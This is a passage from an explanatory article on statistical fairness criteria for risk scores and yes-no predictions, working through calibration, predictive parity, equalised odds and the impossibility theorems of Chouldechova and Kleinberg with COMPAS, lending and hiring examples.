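| | Failed, flagged | Failed, not flagged | Succeeded, flagged | Succeeded, not flagged | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 60% | 60% |
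| Men | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 75% | 43% |
| Men, after adjustment | 800 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 80% | 60% |

Before the adjustment, the FPR and the FNR are both 40% for each sex. Predictions of failure are right more often for men, and predictions of success are right more often for women. The adjustment flags 200 more of the men who fail. This equalises the NPV but widens the gap in the PPV to 20 percentage points, so equal NPV does not guarantee predictive parity.

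### Thresholds, scores and calibration

When a system produces a risk score, people often confuse predictive parity with two conditions on the score itself.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity at a threshold | Among everyone above the threshold, the share of actual positives is the same in every group |
| Equal outcome rates at each score | Among people with any given score s, the share of actual positives is the same in every group |
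| Calibration within groups | Among people with any given score s, the share of actual positives is s in every group |

When applied to a score, sufficiency requires groups to have equal outcome rates at each score. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, call this "between-group calibration", while Chouldechova calls a score that meets it "well-calibrated". COMPAS roughly meets it. According to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), among defendants with a score of 7, the police rearrested 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants. But COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so calibration within groups doesn't apply until someone converts them into probabilities.

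A score can be calibrated for a whole population and badly wrong for the groups within it. Loi and Heitz imagine 100 released prisoners with a risk score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend, as the score predicts. If 81 of them are men and 80 of those men reoffend, then none of the 19 women do.

Even calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk of at least 0.5, and the score is calibrated within two groups. In one group, half of the flagged people have a risk of 0.6 and half have a risk of 0.9. In the other, 80% have a risk of 0.6 and 20% have a risk of 0.9. The PPVs are

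0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

The PPV is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. It therefore depends on how far above the threshold people are, which can differ between groups. Chouldechova notes an exception for scores with only two values, where everyone above the threshold has the same score.

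Predictive parity can also hold when the scores are not calibrated. If 75% of the second group's flagged people reoffended at each score, 0.6 and 0.9, the PPV would be 0.75 in both groups. But among people who scored 0.9, 90% would reoffend in the first group and 75% in the second.

Moving the threshold can create or remove predictive parity. If the threshold is so low that the system flags everyone, each group's PPV is its base rate, so the PPVs differ whenever the base rates do. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity when the lowest flagged score was 5 or higher, but not when it was lower.

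### What equal predictive values can hide

A system can have equal predictive values while ignoring useful information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood. Suppose Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, and Black and white applicants from the same area default equally often. A bank that estimates risk from the neighbourhood alone can then refuse nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones, even though its scores are calibrated for both groups.

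To see the effect on predictive values, suppose a bank flags and refuses applicants whose estimated default risk is above 30%. It assesses 1,000 majority applicants using their full records and 1,000 minority applicants using only their neighbourhood.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 750 |
| Flagged and would default | 100 | 300 |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| Not flagged | 750 | 250 |
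| Not flagged and would default | 75 | 25 |
| NPV | 90% | 90% |

Both predictive values are equal across the groups, so sufficiency holds. But suppose credit records would divide the 750 flagged minority applicants into 450 with a 10% risk of default and 300 with an 85% risk. The bank refuses those 450 people although they are as safe as the majority applicants it accepts. If it checked the records, it would refuse only the other 300, and no applicant would be worse off. Yet the PPV for minority applicants would rise to 85%, and predictive parity would fail. In this case the FPR does indicate a problem, because the bank refuses 67% of the minority applicants who would repay, compared with 18% of the majority applicants who would.

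Ignoring information can also protect a favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* describes a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%, in a place where Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The court's algorithm sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores are all calibrated, but the court detains only Black defendants. Comparing PPVs is impossible because the algorithm flags no white defendants. The paper reports no known evidence that any organisation has done this on purpose, but points out that negligence could have a similar effect.

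A model that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but tells a user little about any individual. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) therefore require that scores also separate positives from negatives about equally well in each group. One way to measure this is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative.

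Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) showed in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* that, under reasonable conditions, a trained score can depart from group calibration only to the extent that its predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Ordinary training for accuracy therefore tends to produce calibrated scores, so a developer who reports calibration may have done nothing further about fairness.

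Requiring predictive parity can also have perverse results. Baumann and colleagues worked out whom a profit-seeking bank would choose if it had to equalise the PPV, where a positive here is an applicant who would repay. Accepting everyone in a group gives a PPV equal to the group's base rate, so to reach a lower PPV the bank must reject some of the group's best applicants. In one simulation, the bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, and the group with the higher repayment rate is a tenth the size of the other. The bank makes the most profit with a PPV of 56% in both groups, which is below the small group's repayment rate. It therefore lends to the riskier members of the small group and rejects the safest ones. If it must also equalise the NPV, in every group but one it will reject some people who are more likely to repay than others it accepts.

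### Whether fairness requires calibration

Redlining shows that calibration is not enough for fairness, but calibration could still be necessary. Hedden argues that it may be the only necessary statistical criterion. He describes a prediction system that is plainly fair and as accurate as any system could be, yet can violate every criterion except calibration within groups, even when base rates are equal. By this test, neither predictive parity nor equal error rates is necessary for fairness. In the example above, if 0.6 and 0.9 are the best estimates anyone could make, the gap between the PPVs of 0.75 and 0.66 does not come from a mistake about either group. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that Hedden gives good reasons for doubt, but contends that his argument does not apply to most machine-learning systems in use.

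Loi and Heitz think that fairness requires calibration only in some settings. They use "unfairness" to mean wrongful discrimination, which typically makes people worse off because they belong to a socially important group, such as men or women.

In Loi and Heitz's first case, a film service shows users the probability p that they will like a film. Watching a film is worth +1 to users who like it and −1 to those who don't, and not watching is worth 0. Watching is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average and makes sense when p is above 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate for women but not for men, men will watch some films they should have skipped and skip others they should have watched. Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination because men are worse off due to their sex. Equal error rates would not prevent it, because men's mistakes might involve films they had a 10% chance of liking, with an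 average loss of 0.8, while women's involved films they had a 40% chance of liking, with an average loss of 0.2.

In the other case, a judge denies parole to prisoners with a high-risk flag. Men and women have different base rates, and the flags use a separate threshold for each sex to equalise the error rates, so a flag implies a different risk for men than for women. Loi and Heitz count only the harm of keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not have reoffended face the same chance of this harm, so neither sex is worse off and there is no discrimination.

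The cases differ because film viewers act on their own scores, while prisoners are affected only by the judge's decision. But the parole case is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems, because the risk score behind the flags is calibrated for both sexes even though the flag is not. Someone who requires calibrated scores but not predictive parity could accept the example. Loi and Heitz reply that one should examine the flag because it is what affects prisoners. Their result also depends on considering people who would reoffend separately from those who would not. They acknowledge that the average harm over all men can differ from the average over all women.

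*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the requirement more generally. It argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and that there is little reason to judge algorithms differently.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for people in different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. In Hu's example, a score of 8 stands for a risk of 80%. The outcome rates among people with that score are as follows, with equal numbers of people in each cell.

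| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a risk of 80% based on her race or age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such figures the reference class problem.

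Calibration for every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that. Any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it got wrong. Multicalibration calibrates scores in many overlapping subgroups, and Hu considers it progress but not a solution.

Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration by race gives two individuals' scores the same meaning. But calibration by race does mean that someone who already knows a person's score would learn nothing more about that person's risk from race alone. This matters if the worry is that judges will interpret scores differently by race. In Hu's example, though, judges would still have a reason to interpret scores differently by sex.

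A system may need to use people's sex to remove that reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are usually less likely than men with comparable records to later commit a violent crime, so a sex-neutral score can overstate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for men and women.

### Use in practice

According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, people who develop or audit criminal justice risk tools typically check them for calibration. For example, Chouldechova cites early findings that the federal courts' PCRA score is calibrated by race but not by sex. Calibration is also an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, where a calibrated test is "free from predictive bias". Direct comparisons of the PPV are common in predictive policing, where Baumann and colleagues say the PPV is usually called the "hit rate".

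*Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) describes calibration as a correction that developers make for each protected subgroup after training, so that a given probability means the same in all of them. Petersen and colleagues used national registry data on more than 400,000 people to assess a model that predicts the risk of major depression. They warn that common measures of calibration error depend heavily on sample size, which can distort comparisons between large and small groups.

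Technology companies have chosen different criteria. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, make predictive parity the default wherever LinkedIn's AI allocates scarce opportunities, such as places in recruiters' search results. Their formula requires equal outcome rates at each score, whereas predictive parity usually means equal PPV at a threshold. They accept that this may preserve existing inequalities. For example, if only 20% of the people qualified for a job are women, women will remain underrepresented in the results. LinkedIn addresses this outside the model, with measures such as telling recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say their choice is consistent with Microsoft's standard and that Meta also builds on predictive parity, though Meta checks it around the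 decision threshold. Google, by contrast, aims to close gaps in the FPR.

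## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict

A company that tries to equalise both predictive values and error rates across groups will almost always fail if the groups have different base rates. Several researchers proved versions of this in 2016 and 2017. Chouldechova's version is the simplest and uses only the four cells of the table.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova linked the FPR to the base rate, the PPV and the FNR in a single equation. To derive it, start from FPR = FP / (FP + TN), then multiply and divide by TP and by the number of actual positives, TP + FN:

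FPR = (TP + FN) / (FP + TN) × FP / TP × TP / (TP + FN).

The first fraction is the number of actual positives for each actual negative, which is the base-rate odds, p / (1 − p). The middle fraction is the number of mistaken flags for each correct one, which is (1 − PPV) / PPV. The last fraction is the TPR, or 1 − FNR. Therefore

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any group that contains actual negatives and at least one true positive. The COMPAS counts confirm it.

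| | Black | White | Black divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds, p / (1 − p) | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 | 1.63 |
| Mistaken flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV) / PPV | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product, which is the FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

If the PPV and the FNR were the same in both groups, the middle two ratios in the last column would be 1. The ratio of the FPRs would then equal the ratio of the base-rate odds, 1.63. Suppose, for example, that COMPAS had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 for everyone, which lie between the actual figures for the two groups. The FPRs would have to be

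1.059 × 0.39 / 0.61 × 0.63 = 0.43 for Black defendants

0.649 × 0.39 / 0.61 × 0.63 = 0.26 for white defendants.

Equalising the PPV and the FNR would still have left an FPR gap of about 16.5 percentage points, which is most of the actual 21.4-point gap that ProPublica objected to.

Under the identity, the gap can appear in the PPV, the FPR or the TPR. If the PPV were 0.61 and the FPR 33% in both groups, the TPR would have to be 49% for Black defendants and 80% for white defendants. COMPAS would then miss Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the reverse of what it did. If both error rates were equal across groups, the predictive values would differ. With a TPR of 63% and an FPR of 35% in both groups, 66% of flagged Black defendants would be rearrested, compared with 54% of flagged white defendants.

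Equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict when base rates differ because a flag multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by TPR / FPR. If error rates are equal, groups that start from different odds end at different odds. Predictive parity requires both groups to end at the same odds, so the multiplier must be larger for the group that starts lower. In Broward County, it would have to be 1.63 times as large for white defendants as for Black defendants. This applies at every threshold, so Chouldechova concluded that COMPAS must have unequal error rates at any cut-off where its PPVs are equal.

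When outcomes are rare, a small difference in base rates can force a large ratio between FPRs. With base rates of 2% and 1%, the odds of the outcome differ by a factor of about two. If the PPV is 50% and the TPR is 80% in both groups, the FPRs are about 1.6% and 0.8%. The gap is less than one percentage point, but actual negatives are flagged about twice as often in the group with the higher base rate.

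### The theorem for risk scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the negative class (actual negatives have the same average score in each group) and balance for the positive class (actual positives have the same average score in each group).

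They prove that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof begins by adding up the scores in one group. If 50 members of the group have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 15, and calibration means that 15 of them are actual positives. The same holds at every other score. The scores in the whole group therefore add up to its number of actual positives, so the average score equals the base rate p.

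Now let m₀ be the average score of the group's actual negatives and m₁ the average score of its actual positives. The group's overall average is a weighted average of the two, so

(1 − p) × m₀ + p × m₁ = p.

Rearranging gives

m₀ = p / (1 − p) × (1 − m₁).

The two balance conditions make m₀ and m₁ the same in groups a and b. Writing the equation for each group and subtracting one from the other leaves

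[p_a / (1 − p_a) − p_b / (1 − p_b)] × (1 − m₁) = 0.

At least one of the factors must be zero. If the factor in square brackets is zero, the base rates are equal. If 1 − m₁ is zero, then m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every actual positive must then have a score of 1 and every actual negative a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

The rearranged equation closely resembles Chouldechova's identity, with m₀, the average score of actual negatives, in place of the FPR and 1 − m₁ in place of the FNR. If a calibrated score averaged 0.6 for rearrested defendants in both groups in Broward County, it would average 0.42 for Black defendants who were not rearrested and 0.26 for white defendants who were not rearrested.

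Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group are actual positives. A score of 0.5 for everyone in one group and a perfect score for everyone in the other would be calibrated in both, but the average score of actual negatives would be 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. A score of 0.5 for everyone in both groups would satisfy all three conditions but wouldn't distinguish actual positives from actual negatives.

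The theorem applies even to very capable scoring methods. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the scorer knows exactly what share of people with each combination of features are actual positives. They also allowed the features to reveal a person's group and the scorer to assign scores partly at random. More data or a better algorithm therefore cannot remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. Even a score that only almost satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

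### Separation and sufficiency

Both results are cases of a more general conflict between separation (score independent of group given the outcome) and sufficiency (outcome independent of group given the score). For people in group a with score s, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a positive outcome = p_a / (1 − p_a) × P(R = s given Y = 1, A = a) / P(R = s given Y = 0, A = a).

Sufficiency makes the left side the same for every group. Separation does the same for the ratio of probabilities on the right. If that ratio is neither zero nor infinite, the base-rate odds must be equal as well. A single score that some actual positives and some actual negatives both receive is therefore enough to rule out unequal base rates. If no such score exists, each score belongs only to positives or only to negatives, and anyone who knows what the scores mean can predict perfectly. (For continuous scores, probability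 densities replace the probabilities.)

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, state conditions under which the conflict arises. Each output value must occur in both groups, and both outcomes must be possible among the members of each group who receive that value. Separation and sufficiency can then both hold only if group is independent of outcome and output jointly, which requires the groups to have equal base rates and the same distribution of outputs.

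The general conflict also follows from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If a score satisfies sufficiency, replacing each value with the share of actual positives among the people who receive it makes the score calibrated within groups. If the original score also satisfies separation, the new one does too. Separation implies both balance conditions, so the earlier proof applies.

For a yes-no prediction, separation means equalised odds, and sufficiency means equal PPV and equal NPV. If only PPV must be equal, there are more exceptions to the conflict. The table lists the main exceptions when base rates differ but TPR and FPR are the same in both groups.

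| Prediction | Equal PPV? | Equal NPV? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | yes, 100% | yes, 100% |
| No false positives, but some missed positives | yes, 100% | no |
| No missed positives, but some false positives | no | yes, 100% |
| Flags nobody | undefined | no |
| Flags everybody | no | undefined |

(A system that flags only actual negatives, or leaves only actual positives unflagged, provides further exceptions that nobody would want.)

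The employer in an earlier example illustrates the second row. It made offers to 8 of 16 qualified men and 1 of 2 qualified women, and to nobody unqualified. Equalised odds holds, and the PPV is 100% for both sexes, although 80% of the men and only 10% of the women were qualified. The system missed half of the qualified applicants, so even an imperfect predictor can combine equalised odds with predictive parity when base rates differ, if it has no false positives. The NPV still differs between the sexes, because 33% of the rejected men were unqualified, compared with 95% of the rejected women.

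These conflicts arise when both criteria apply to the same output. A risk score and the flags based on it are separate outputs, and Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can sometimes produce flags with equal error rates. But when base rates differ, those flags will still have unequal predictive values unless one of the exceptions applies. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), even true probabilities generally violate predictive parity once a single threshold turns them into flags.

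### A weaker condition than calibration

One might try to avoid the conflict by requiring something weaker than calibration. Calibration requires scores to be accurate as well as to mean the same thing for every group, and one could regard accuracy as separate from fairness. For example, a score that overstated every group's risk by the same amount would fail calibration but might still be even-handed.

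In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) examined base rate tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in every group. A calibrated score always meets this condition, because the difference is zero in each group. They give an example, with two groups of three people, of a score that tracks base rates without being calibrated.

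| | Actual positives | Base rate | Calibrated score for everyone | Tracking score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Hispanic | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The tracking score is too high by 1/6 in both groups. Neither score satisfies the balance conditions, which Stewart and colleagues call equalised odds, since actual negatives have a higher average score in the Asian group. They proved that the combination is impossible outside the usual two exceptions. In the notation used above,

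average score − base rate = (1 − p) × m₀ + p × m₁ − p = m₀ − p × (m₀ + 1 − m₁).

If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, the expression can be the same only if p is also the same or m₀ + 1 − m₁ is zero. Since neither m₀ nor 1 − m₁ can be negative, their sum is zero only when m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. The conflict therefore remains even without the accuracy part of calibration.

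Stewart and colleagues also state, without proof, that the same impossibility holds if the average score is divided by the base rate instead of subtracting one from the other. This version has another exception. The ratio is m₁ + m₀ × (1 − p) / p, so if every actual negative has a score of 0, it equals m₁ whatever the base rate. The employer's offers are again a counterexample. With a score of 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection, the average score is half the base rate for each sex (0.4 against 0.8 for men, and 0.05 against 0.1 for women). Equalised odds also holds, even though the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The impossibility therefore holds for ratios only if some actual negatives score above 0.

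### No finite list of criteria is enough

Even if an auditor finds a longer list of criteria that can hold together, satisfying them all still leaves room for violating another. Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that this is true of any finite list. How much the result matters depends on what they count as a criterion.

Smola and Smola's basic definition of a fairness criterion uses a numerical function of a person's features. The criterion holds if the function has the same average in both groups. For demographic parity, the function equals 1 if the system flags someone with those features and 0 otherwise. They extend the definition to equal error rates by averaging only over people with the same true outcome, and to calibration by letting the function also depend on the outcome. Predictive parity compares ratios of averages, so they approximate it with a series of simpler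 comparisons.

The theorem implies that if the distribution of features differs between the groups, some further criterion fails even when every criterion on a finite list holds. For example, let everyone in one group be 40 years old, and let half of another group be 30 and half 50. The average age is 40 in both groups, but the average of age squared is 1,600 in the first group and 1,700 in the second. Adding a comparison of average squared age to the list would reveal this difference, but other groups could match on both averages and still differ.

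The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow's extent in one direction. If the groups differ, the arrow has nonzero length. When every criterion on the list gives zero, the arrow is perpendicular to all the listed directions, and a new criterion that measures along the arrow will detect the difference. Unlike the conflict between error rates and predictive values, this failure to meet a new criterion after meeting all the others can occur when base rates are equal.

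Smola and Smola's theorem shows that no finite list of criteria can establish that two groups have identical data, which is a much stronger condition than what most people mean by fairness. It doesn't imply that no algorithm can be shown to be fair, because the further criterion may have no moral importance and need not involve the predictions at all. If an employer's records included shoe size, for example, average shoe size would differ between men and women even if the hiring system ignored it. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

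The theorem also requires a score with infinitely many possible values. A yes-no prediction has two values, so the two equalities in equalised odds are enough to establish separation. For the ten COMPAS scores, comparing the groups at nine thresholds for each outcome would be enough. But if a score can take any value between 0 and 1, equal error rates at finitely many thresholds cannot establish separation, because the distributions may differ between those thresholds. The theorem covers only comparisons between two groups with a yes-no outcome, and does not address causal definitions of fairness or definitions that compare individuals.

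A finite list of criteria may capture most of the difference in a particular dataset, even where it can't remove every difference. Smola and Smola chose criteria that follow the main directions in which people's features vary. On COMPAS data, two of these criteria left about 10% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants. On California census income data, it took 30 criteria to reach the same level. However, these criteria are statistical summaries of the data and do not correspond to familiar measures such as the FPR.

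Smola and Smola describe infinite lists that can establish independence, separation or sufficiency for a score. Independence, the general form of demographic parity, means that scores have the same distribution in every group. When base rates differ, any two of the three properties conflict.

| Properties required | Result when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | The score carries no information about the outcome |
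| Separation and sufficiency | The score must predict perfectly |
| Independence and sufficiency | No score satisfies both |

For yes-no predictions, the first row follows from the formula for the share of a group that the system flags:

share flagged = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the same share of each group can be predicted positive only if TPR = FPR, which makes the predictions no better than drawing lots. The last row follows because sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups. If the scores also had the same distribution in both groups, the base rates would have to be equal.

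Smola and Smola seem to overstate their result when they call their theorem the source of the older impossibility results. The older results concern criteria that can't all hold at once, while the new theorem concerns criteria that do hold but leave something unchecked. They say the proofs for the last two rows use only averages of a score's outcome rates. Those proofs would work without the theorem on finite lists.

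### Earlier work on educational tests

Researchers in educational testing had found much of this by the 1970s. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace that research to the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prompted questions about whether tests for jobs and college places discriminated. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if a common prediction formula consistently predicted results that were too low for its members, and biased in the group's favour if the predictions were consistently too high. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed instead that the number of people selected divided by the number who would succeed should be the same in each group. For COMPAS, if we replace selections with flags and successes with new arrests, this ratio is 2,174 / 1,901 = 1.14 for Black defendants and 854 / 966 = 0.88 for white defendants.

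Also in 1971, Richard Darlington expressed the competing standards as correlations. Suppose the true outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score. Cleary's standard then requires a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between group and score, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. Another standard requires group and score to be uncorrelated once the outcome is known, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe, however, that translating Cleary's standard into correlations requires an extra assumption about normal distributions.

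Modern criteria followed soon afterwards. Nancy Cole proposed equal TPR in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal PPV the same year without endorsing it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal TPR together with equal TNR (equalised odds), and equal PPV together with equal NPV. They wanted to treat selection as a problem of maximising social benefit, including the benefit of reducing disadvantage, rather than choose between such criteria. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness then seems to have stopped. Testers had got little guidance from the competing definitions on which to prefer, and Linn warned that "Values are implicit in the models."

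### What the theorems leave open

The modern theorems don't settle that choice either, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict. Someone who thinks fairness requires only calibration can accept unequal error rates, and someone who cares only about error rates can accept unequal predictive values. But someone who considers both necessary must either give up one requirement or conclude that every imperfect prediction is unfair when base rates differ. The second option is consistent, but it would make nearly all risk assessment unfair and would not help anyone choose between two imperfect systems.

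The theorems also don't show that any particular gap was unavoidable. COMPAS had unequal PPVs and FNRs, and its FPRs differed by a factor of 1.91. Equal PPVs and FNRs would have required a factor of only 1.63. The theorems don't explain why the base rates differ either. The arithmetic is the same whether the recorded outcomes reflect people's behaviour, the way police make arrests, or mistakes in the data.

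Replacing an algorithm with a person does not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to scores from human decision-makers, and Chouldechova's identity requires only counts of predictions and outcomes. Judges might make fewer mistakes than COMPAS, or different ones. But if, in each group, judges in Broward County were right about 61% of the defendants they considered high risk and missed 37% of those who were later rearrested, their false positive rates would have to be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

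## Which combinations remain possible, and at what cost

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but few people would call a system unfair because two rates differ by half a percentage point. However, even nearly satisfying Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How much this restricts systems in practice depends on how close the base rates must be.

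### Allowing a margin

For yes-no predictions, Chouldechova's identity determines a group's FPR from its base rate, PPV and TPR. Suppose two groups both have a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6, and one has a base rate of 30%. That group's FPR is then 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.6, or 11.0%. The other group's FPR depends on its own base rate.

| Base rate of the other group | Its FPR | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
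| 35% | 13.8% | 2.8 | 1.26 |
| 40% | 17.1% | 6.1 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 25.7% | 14.7 | 2.33 |

A margin of five points is therefore enough for base rates of 30% and 35%, but not for 30% and 50%. Allowing small differences in the PPV or the TPR makes more combinations possible. In the first row, raising the PPV from 0.70 to 0.72 in the group with the higher base rate would lower the ratio from 1.26 to 1.14.

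Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that such margins make the impossibility results much less restrictive than people assume. They used five datasets, on school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American census survey. From these they formed 32 pairs of an outcome to predict and a way of grouping people, such as passing a history exam and sex. For each pair, they searched for a set of people to flag, with a PPV of at most 70%, such that the FPR, FNR and PPV were all similar across groups. They counted a rate as similar if each group's value was between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. Like Than, they preferred ratios so that large relative gaps between low rates would not count as similar.

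In 15 of the 32 cases, a suitable set existed whatever share of people the system had to flag. In 14 it existed for only some shares, and in 3 for none. Bell and colleagues point out that solutions were easier to find when base rates were close together or near 50%. The odds in Chouldechova's identity reflect both patterns. In the three failures, the highest group's base-rate odds were 2.7 to 3.9 times the lowest group's, compared with at most 2.4 times in all but one of the successes.

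The exception is the diabetes data, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had a positive outcome, so the women's odds were about 11 times the men's. A solution still existed when the system flagged only 5% to 10% of patients. Bell and colleagues attribute the advantage of flagging few people to the higher PPV that a calibrated score then achieves. Their choice to compare FNRs probably helps too. If a system finds 5% of the actual positives in one group and 20% in another, the FNRs are 95% and 80%, which pass the test even though actual positives in the second group are four times as likely to be flagged.

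The search in these experiments used the true outcomes to decide whom to flag, so the results show only that a suitable set of people exists. A fair prediction requires such a set, but a real system also has to identify those people from their features, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train one that can.

A margin that applies to only some rates can also allow a large gap in another, as COMPAS shows. Suppose the Broward courts cancelled 35% of the flags on Black defendants at random and changed nothing for white defendants. The PPV, TPR and FPR would then be roughly equal across the two groups, with gaps of 3.8, 5.5 and 5.7 points. But the score would miss 53% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%, and the gap in the NPV would grow from 6 points to more than 15. Whoever sets the margin should therefore also check the rates it does not cover.

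### Combinations that can hold exactly

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, worked out which criteria can hold exactly when base rates differ. They considered seven:

- demographic parity
- equal TPR
- equal FPR
- equal PPV
- equal NPV
- equal accuracy
- "treatment equality", an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives

They count a combination as possible if it can hold across a range of base rates and still leaves the cells of the table some freedom to vary.

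Any two of the seven criteria can hold together, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. Once the base rates are fixed, two numbers determine each group's table, so two groups have four. Each criterion normally leaves one fewer of these free to vary, so a fourth criterion can hold only if it follows from the other three, and none does.

The five possible sets of three are less similar than the count suggests. Simple algebra shows what each one requires.

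| Criteria | What they require when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal TPR, equal FPR | Predictions no better than drawing lots |
| Equal TPR, equal FPR, equal accuracy | The TPR equals the TNR |
| Equal PPV, equal NPV, equal accuracy | The PPV equals the NPV |
| Equal TPR, equal PPV, treatment equality | Nothing beyond equal TPR and equal PPV |
| Equal FPR, equal NPV, treatment equality | Nothing beyond equal FPR and equal NPV |

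Defrance and De Bie accept the combination in the top row because their definition doesn't require predictions to be useful.

Equalised odds and equal accuracy can hold together when the TPR equals the TNR. A group's accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, where p is its base rate, so if the two rates are equal, accuracy doesn't depend on p. For example, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% give an accuracy of 80% in every group. Accuracy is also the average of the PPV and the NPV, weighted by the shares of people flagged and not flagged. If both predictive values are 80%, accuracy is 80% whatever share the system flags. The base rate must then lie between 20%, if the system flags nobody, and 80%, if it flags everybody.

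If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same positive predictive value (PPV), they also satisfy treatment equality, meaning that they have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have 400 and 200 actual positives, and the TPR and PPV are both 75% in each group. The first group then has 100 false negatives and 100 false positives, and the second has 50 of each, so the ratio is 1 in both groups.

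| | 400 positives | 200 positives |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 150 |
| False negatives | 100 | 50 |
| False positives | 100 | 50 |
| True negatives | 500 | 750 |
| FPR | 16.7% | 6.3% |

Halving the number of actual positives halves both false positives and false negatives, so their ratio stays at 1. The number of actual negatives doesn't halve, so the false positive rate differs.

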